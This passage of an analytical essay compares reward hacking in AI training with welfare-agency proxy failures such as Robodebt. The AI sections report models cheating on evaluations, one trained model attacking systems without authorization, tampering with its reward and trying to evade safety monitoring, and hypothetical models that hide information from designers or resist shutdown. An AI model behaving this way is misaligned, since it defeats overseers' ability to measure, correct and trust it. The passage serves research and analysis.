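| 2.72 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 10.8 | −0.89 |

At a distance of 4, for example, the gold score is 4 × (1 − 0.5 × 1.386), or about 1.23. The gold score peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, which here is a distance of 2.72. Someone who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop there. By a distance of 9, the model is worse than before training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as proxy optimization that leaves the true reward lower than the starting model's. By that definition, a model at a distance of 4 has not yet hacked the reward, although its gold score is past its peak.

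Gao and colleagues related the curve to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Under standard assumptions, random error in the proxy slows the gold score's growth but can't make it fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which training produces answers unlike any in the reward model's own training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

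The developer could reduce the effect by using a larger reward model, which had a smaller *β*, or more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The developer could also collect new labels and retrain the reward model during training. If *α* and *β* stay the same, splitting the distance *d* into *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds *βd* log *k* to the gold score. In the example, four stages would raise the score at a distance of 4 from 1.23 to 4.00. Gao and colleagues derived the *βd* log *k* gain from their formula but did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short stages.

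The experiment doesn't capture any difference between what people label as better and what they really want, because the gold model was never wrong. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. That study used another language model's judgments to measure quality.

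### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

Two theoretical papers address how often a proxy can fail in this way. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. At least one change of policy then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

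"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy rewards the robot only for the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reversal is possible again if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A 50 percent chance of cleaning the attic earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen for certain earns nothing and is worth 1. The proxy and the owner's values are then a hackable pair, because they rank these two options in opposite orders.

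Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if every mixture of actions is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one scores every policy the same. If the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy outside these two cases. They stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because training may not find the harmful change.

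Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with a random true reward and proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it can't be applied to language models.

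They also offer a geometric explanation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that increases the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly the same direction, training improves both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and the new direction can reduce the true reward. A developer who knows how far the two directions can differ can stop training before the true reward could start to fall. In the experiments, stopping early prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

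### Cheating in current models

The clearest sign that reward hacking affects the most capable models is the trouble it has caused for their testers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

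METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
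| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts sounds like a fair compromise, but it left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also noted that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats, so the rate is partly a property of the test. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

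It is less clear whether cheating is becoming more common. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, concludes that models are cheating on tests more often and in more sophisticated ways. The programming benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) found a downward trend in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models, though OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. It concluded that the reward hacking previously reported in Claude models had been resolved in recent versions.

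"Resolved" is a strong claim to base on a test with twenty tasks. In that study, more models tended to cheat on harder tasks, and *EvilGenie* could not rule out that better models cheat on harder problems than before. The invented example above gives a reason to expect this, since exploits gain the most where honest attempts rarely succeed. Anthropic is less optimistic about its own models. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving them, it wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misbehavior was.

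### When cheating spreads beyond the training tasks

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its tests, to misaligned behavior that nobody had trained directly. Their models learned to reward hack in production training, on the kind of tasks Anthropic uses for its actual products. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced the effect with other training tasks.

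In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) went on to create the problem deliberately at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. (An environment is a task and the software that runs and scores it.) They wanted to see what ordinary training might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

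The model learned to cheat in training, and then behaved more harmfully in simulated tests. It attacked computer systems without authorization to obtain answers, interfered with its own reward, and tried to get around safety monitoring. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack in these tests. This is good evidence that the training caused the change. But training a second model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the amount of extra training.

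The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no harmful action that would have earned a high reward, so ordinary tests of its behavior gave little warning. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for recent real incidents, but don't claim that it caused them.

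### What behavior reveals about goals

All of this evidence shows what models did, but it does not establish that they want reward, because the same cheating can have different causes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, from narrow learned habits. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will score it. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes that good behavior scores well.

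Asking the model doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because it can act on a belief without mentioning it and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore defines reward-seeking experimentally, as how much the model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model. They trained one on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different one. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used the style graders reward in its documents in 90 percent of its programs, and the second copy used that same style in 20 percent, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities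 would show no gap, and one that followed the user would show a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that preceded any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training continued, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The late version was also much more likely to break a promise if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what. As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, trained the same way, changed far less.

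These experiments show that beliefs about the grader influence what some models do, which a count of cheating attempts cannot show. They do not settle why, because the definition used counts a model as a reward-seeker whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to protect some other aim. The published results for o3 also come from unfinished versions, so they don't measure the product people used.

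Research on models' internal activity suggests a less calculating cause. *Breaking Bad* (2026) used 1,774 short narratives about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which mentioned cheating, to find a pattern of activity in three models that grows stronger as a model reports more failures. In one experiment, weakening the pattern cut the rate of cheating from 97 to 39 percent. In one model, runs that ended in cheating began to differ from honest failures about five turns beforehand. Models here seem to resort to cheating after repeated failure, and the result can be explained without a plan to collect reward or a desire for it. But the pattern can't be the whole cause, because the model still cheated in more than a third of cases when the pattern was weakened.

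### The four questions for each layer

| | Developer | Training algorithm | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the options? | Tasks, rewards, safeguards, length of training | Parameter settings | Actions during a task |
| What scored them? | Test results and observed misbehavior, among other things | The reward | In some cases, visible test results or beliefs about the grader |
| Did results change later choices? | Yes, in documented cases | Yes, at every update | Sometimes, within a task |
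| Did pressure on the score damage the goal? | Possible, but hard to observe | Yes, in many experiments | Yes, when the model cheats to pass |

The training algorithm is the clearest optimizer of the three. Code specifies its options, its score and how it responds to results. In experiments such as those by Gao and colleagues and in *Countdown-Code*, performance on the true goal gets worse as the reward rises. The answer to the fourth question still depends on whether the reward was a fair measure of that goal before training began.

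Whether a trained model is optimizing depends on the kind of behavior. A model that skips hard tests by habit is not optimizing, however much reward the habit earned in the past. A coding model that runs the tests and tries something else whenever they fail, until they pass, meets the working definition of an optimizer for the length of the task, because it chooses by a score and responds to results even though its parameters stay fixed. None of these experiments establishes the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

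Developers adjust their choices too. After its incidents, Anthropic added new pre-release tests and renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior. It also believes that earlier changes to its training environments made its newer models behave better, though it presents this as a hypothesis. A developer that works this way is also optimizing a proxy, the amount of misbehavior its tests detect. That amount could fall because models behave better or because they hide their misbehavior better. For this reason, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct.

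## Whether the comparison between welfare agencies and AI training holds

A developer who changes a model's training because tests detected misbehavior acts much like a benefits office that changes its checks because its savings were too low. Both rely on a proxy that can improve while the outcome they want gets worse. The comparison between welfare scandals and AI training depends on this similarity.

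In its strongest form, the argument doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith. An agency's job is to pay people correctly, but checking whether payments are correct is expensive, so the people in charge favor whatever brings in more money. Some ways of bringing in money have nothing to do with correct payment, such as billing people who don't answer letters, and under enough pressure the agency ends up using them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a machine-learning example in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Nobody at OpenAI wanted that, and by the same reasoning, false debts could arise without anyone in either government wanting them.

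The comparison with AI training fails for Robodebt if it is applied to the software, because the averaging calculation had no alternatives to choose from and no score to increase. A revised version compares the institution to the training process and treats the code as what the institution produced.

| AI training | Welfare agency |
|---|---|
| Developer, who chooses the reward | Ministers and ministries, who set a savings target |
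| Reward | Yield, or the number of completed reviews |
| Training algorithm | Managers who adjust the checks after seeing the figures |
| Parameters | Thresholds, selection rules, number of claims checked |
| Update | A decision to change one of these |
| Trained model | The code and office routines in use at the time |

The Dutch savings target fits this table fairly well. Robodebt doesn't, because officials are not known to have changed the scheme in response to its actual savings. The last row is the weakest match in both countries. A program that divides income by 26 can't try another approach when a test fails, as some trained models can. The Dutch risk model was itself trained with its own learning algorithm, so in that case one training process ran inside another.

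### Contracts and rewards with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to pursue the principal's aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that specifying a reward for an AI system is the same kind of problem. The ideal solution would be a complete contingent contract, which sets out what the agent receives for every action in every situation. In practice, people can rarely write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

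Contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons. The people who write them can't foresee every situation, and may decide that working out the rare ones isn't worth the effort. They also have to leave out contract terms that no court could verify and goals that nobody knows how to make a machine learn. They leave some gaps deliberately, expecting to fill them when they have more information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

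The Dutch tax authority's agreement with other ministries had such a gap. It required the authority to compensate them for a shortfall in savings but set no penalty for leaving objections unanswered. Economists call this a multitasking problem, in which rewarding a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. For this reason, Holmström and Milgrom suggested that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their students' test scores. In late 2018, as the theory predicts, the benefits office moved staff from handling objections to carrying out checks.

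Under some conditions, a principal can remove the conflict by selling the project to the agent, who pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns. The Dutch agreement was only a partial sale, since the authority bore any shortfall but gained nothing from a surplus. A full sale would not have protected claimants, because the authority would have bought the yield, and stopping an allowance by mistake could add as much to the yield as stopping one correctly. In AI, the equivalent of a full sale is giving the machine the true human goal, which nobody knows how to write down.

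The same paper gives a reason to expect people to do better than machines. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms will walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. Someone who breaks the vase may owe damages, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

Welfare officials worked under many rules and norms of this kind, which often failed. Legal advice against income averaging did not stop Robodebt, and the highest Dutch administrative court, whose job was to fill gaps in the law, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits for eight years. Courts eventually acted against both practices, five weeks apart in late 2019. An institution's rules and norms are therefore a safeguard that machines lack, but they can take years to work.

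*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports Hadfield's suggestion that the principal-agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy. A theory that broad may be right, but it can't explain why one agency harmed people when others with similar gaps in their instructions did not.

### Proxy failure as a general mechanism

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue more broadly that bureaucracies, AI systems, brains and animals are all examples of one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and the agents can be teachers, companies or the possible strategies of an AI system.

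They expect pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. Nobody has to intend the failure. Oliver Braganza, one of the paper's four authors, gives peacocks as an example in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). According to one theory, a large tail was at first a useful sign of a male's fitness. The peahens' preference for large tails then set off an arms race, although no peacock meant to cheat.

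In this account, an organization can be a regulator at one level and an agent at another. This suits the Dutch case better than a single comparison with a training run, because each level had its own proxy, which could fail separately. Other ministries held the tax authority to a savings figure, managers pushed their teams to complete more cases, and the learning algorithm fitted its weights to staff verdicts.

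John and colleagues also explain why some failures last. A company with damaging internal targets may lose customers and go bankrupt, which limits the failure, but some public institutions face no such threat. Robodebt fits this description, since it lost money for years and no competitor could replace it. AI developers do have competitors, but competition only pushes them to fix failures that customers notice.

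Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models when maximizing a proxy does harm. In the model, several features of the world matter and compete for limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources that kept one above that level could be used to raise the proxy further. Neth argues that this makes things worse than they were if the starting point is reasonably balanced, meaning that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum and losing it completely would outweigh any possible gain.

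In Neth's example, the features *x* and *y* are equally valuable, and 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> cannot exceed 20. The proxy counts only *x*. Suppose *x* is checking benefit claims, *y* is handling objections, and an office starts with 3 of each. Neth gives the first and last rows of the table below, and the others follow from the same limit if the office cuts *y* only when it has to.

| Checking (*x*) | Objections (*y*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
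|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A target of 3.5 helps because the office can reach it without cutting its work on objections, while a target of 4.2 does harm. The starting point also matters, since an office that began with 2 of each would gain slightly even from maximizing *x*, from 4 to 4.25.

Neth's general result applies to maximizing a proxy, so it doesn't directly cover the Dutch agreement, which only required meeting a fixed target. Whether a fixed target does damage depends on how high it is relative to the staff available. The transfer of staff in late 2018 suggests that the Dutch target had become harmful by then.

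The model also applies only if there is a true goal that the proxy falls short of. If ministers wanted Robodebt's forecast savings as an end in themselves, the savings weren't a proxy for anything the ministers wanted. They were at most a poor proxy for the correct payments the public needed.

### Doubts about institutions as optimizers

John and colleagues call anything with an "apparent goal" a regulator, and they accept talk of goals that nobody consciously holds if it helps explain the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimizer by its internal search, would object that even a brick has an apparent goal in this sense. Such a loose standard makes it too easy to find a goal that fits. An observer could claim that Robodebt maximized savings, then learn that it lost money and claim instead that it maximized forecast savings. The second claim is credible only as far as budget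 records and testimony independently support it.

An agency also tries to do several things at once: pay people quickly, catch fraud, stay within its staff budget and protect its minister from bad publicity. John and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses consistently between all possible options must in effect be ranking them on a single scale, but they concede that not every goal works this way. A department that hurries reviews one year and slows them the next after bad publicity may have no stable ranking. People can also disagree about what counts as failure, because a blocked payment that helps the budget may ruin a family.

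Welfare agencies and AI training also don't share a mathematical law. John and colleagues acknowledge that the existing formal models belong to particular fields and that it is unclear how they relate to one another. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models can't be used to predict what will happen in a tax office, even if Goodhart's law describes both.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish human agents, who bring their own interests to the job and need incentives to serve someone else's, from AI systems, which are meant to share their designer's goal from the beginning. They don't think this separates the two cases completely, because once training begins with a faulty reward, the system can do well by that reward in ways that harm the designer's interests. This creates a similar conflict of interest.

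### How closely the two processes match

| | Welfare agencies | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| How often do results change choices? | Monthly in the 2013 Dutch pilot, then two documented adjustments to protect the yield in about five years | At every update |
| How closely do choices follow the score? | Loosely, alongside law, politics and staffing | By a formula |
| Can participants refuse? | Yes, at some personal cost | Parameters can't, though a trained model might resist changes |
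| Does anyone know the goal is being missed? | Often | The algorithm has only the reward, though developers may notice |

AI training provides far more rounds of feedback than a welfare agency gets. In the invented training run described earlier, the exploit took over most attempts within ten rounds, but it would have appeared in only about 5 percent after two. An agency that makes two adjustments is unlikely to discover a strange new way of raising its score by trial and error. However, a single agency decision can have a far larger effect than a single model update. One decision in the 2015 budget committed the Australian government to hundreds of thousands of reviews. The worst harm in the welfare cases came mostly from a few large, deliberate choices like this one, and much less from gradual drift.

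In training, every reward enters the calculation, so even a small difference can change the parameters. A manager may ignore a small shortfall or lack the staff to correct it. Braganza recommends combining proxies for different aspects of the goal, so that one exposes damage done by another, but an institution can neglect an added measure. The Dutch benefits office moved staff away from handling objections even though it already had a standard for answering them on time. When a developer adds a second measure to the reward, it enters the training calculation automatically, although Neth warns that even a set of proxies can leave out something important.

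People can object or refuse to take part, but the objections of Australian social services officials and Sandra Palmen's memo in the Netherlands slowed the harm at best. A parameter can't object to an update, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a future system that withholds information from its designers to protect its existing reward. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. A machine that resisted correction could be protecting the faulty measure, whereas the officials were trying to bring their agencies back to the goal.

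Knowing that a metric is faulty helps only if someone can act on that knowledge. Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016) argues that metrics can keep driving a bureaucracy's behavior even when everyone involved can see that the behavior is harmful to its goals. Robodebt partly fits this description, since some staff knew how inaccurate averaging was, but bad news often failed to reach those who could act on it. A principal can sometimes have good reason to know less. In a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, a poorly informed principal is less likely to overrule the agent, so the agent has more reason to investigate. Nobody at the top of Robodebt used their ignorance to encourage investigation. The department already had much of the information it needed to correct itself, whereas a training algorithm can't detect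 a faulty reward unless someone supplies new information.

### Deception or a flawed measure

Officials who hide a legal defect are deceiving people, and calling this proxy failure makes it sound like a measurement problem. The 2026 anti-corruption findings against two Robodebt officials were for intentionally misleading people.

One reply is that a flawed measure can give people a reason to deceive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list strategic silence as one cause of incomplete contracts. Someone who knows a term is missing may not mention it, because doing so would reveal information that makes the deal less valuable to them. The Robodebt submission to Cabinet resembles this, because explaining averaging would have put the forecast savings at risk.

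This reply explains the motive for the lie, but the lie still wasn't an innocent side effect of measurement. For Robodebt, the objection therefore defeats the strongest form of the comparison, in which harm arises without anyone having to do wrong. The objection is much weaker for the Dutch adjustments of 2015 and 2018, which didn't require anyone to hide a legal problem.

### Whether the code and the institution can be separated

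Managers could bill so many people only because software made billing cheap, and the software could process only the cases that managers released. Perhaps the managers and the software should count as a single optimizer, just as a thermostat and a boiler together keep a room at 20 degrees when neither could do so alone.

Software and the institution that uses it can depend on each other and still have different faults, so engineers can find out which one is broken. Robodebt's officers produced the same kind of false debt by hand, so the people's role can be separated from the code's, even though harm on that scale required both.

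The objection is stronger for the Dutch pilot of 2013, in which the staff, the model and the officials who retuned it all influenced one another, so no single part explains the result. Even so, each part needed its own remedy. Reminder letters could have improved the verdicts without changing the software, but removing nationality as an indicator meant changing the model.

### Whether the word hides the people responsible

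A ministry can't feel ashamed or go to prison, and saying that it optimized a proxy may stop people from asking who set the target and who knew about the damage. John and colleagues describe nonhuman systems in human terms because they find this useful and concise, and they stress that proxy failure requires no awareness. This point is harmless when applied to peahens, but readers who apply it to a government department could take "no intention is needed" to mean that nobody intended anything.

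The working definition reduces this risk because applying it requires identifying who had the options and who changed their choice. The Australian inquiries answered similar questions in detail and named the officials concerned. The Dutch evidence is less satisfactory because the official account attributes the 2015 and 2018 adjustments to the benefits office without identifying who made the decisions. The objection therefore still applies to those adjustments, which are the clearest case of optimizing in either country.

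Explaining a scandal by its incentives doesn't excuse the people involved. If faulty measures are as predictable as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim, people who tie an agency's money to a number have a duty to look for side effects. But replacing the managers while keeping the same target would leave their successors under the same pressure, so the target also needs to change.

### Which inferences about AI survive

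Robodebt supports the inference that overseers learn too little when they depend on reports from people who benefit from good results. This applies to a company's reports about its own models and to a model's account of its own work, and it doesn't require showing that the company or the model is an optimizer. Robodebt can't support the stronger inference that a flawed measure is enough to cause a disaster, in a government or in AI training, because deception was also involved.

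The separability objection also limits what Robodebt shows about software. The case is a good reason to examine the institution before blaming a simple program, but not to assume that software is always just an instrument. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* imagines an AI insurance agent that is told to clear a backlog of claims and might simply deny them all. If such an agent tried different approaches and kept whichever cleared the backlog fastest, it would be an optimizer by the working definition. The example is hypothetical, but it differs from Robodebt, whose averaging calculation did not search for better approaches. The Dutch pilot's lesson for AI is to test the whole cycle as well as its parts, because people and a learning system influenced each other.

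Despite the objection about responsibility, we can still infer that the people who choose a reward and decide whether to continue training are answerable for the result. Neth's most practical advice is to pursue a proxy only until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. That requires someone who can notice the decline and is free to act on it. Neth accepts that institutions may have legal reasons to carry on. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Robodebt from 2016, believed that Cabinet's decision left him no choice. A developer may instead face commercial pressure to continue.

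Some advice for AI developers doesn't depend on the welfare cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed, so that training doesn't sacrifice cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to reward. This advice follows from the economics of multitasking, and the Dutch transfer of staff only illustrates it. Neth argues that AI training carries a special risk because it applies so much optimization pressure. The welfare agencies applied less, since they rarely made adjustments and their targets were fixed. The number of false debts in Australia or the Netherlands therefore can't be used to estimate how often a training run will go wrong.
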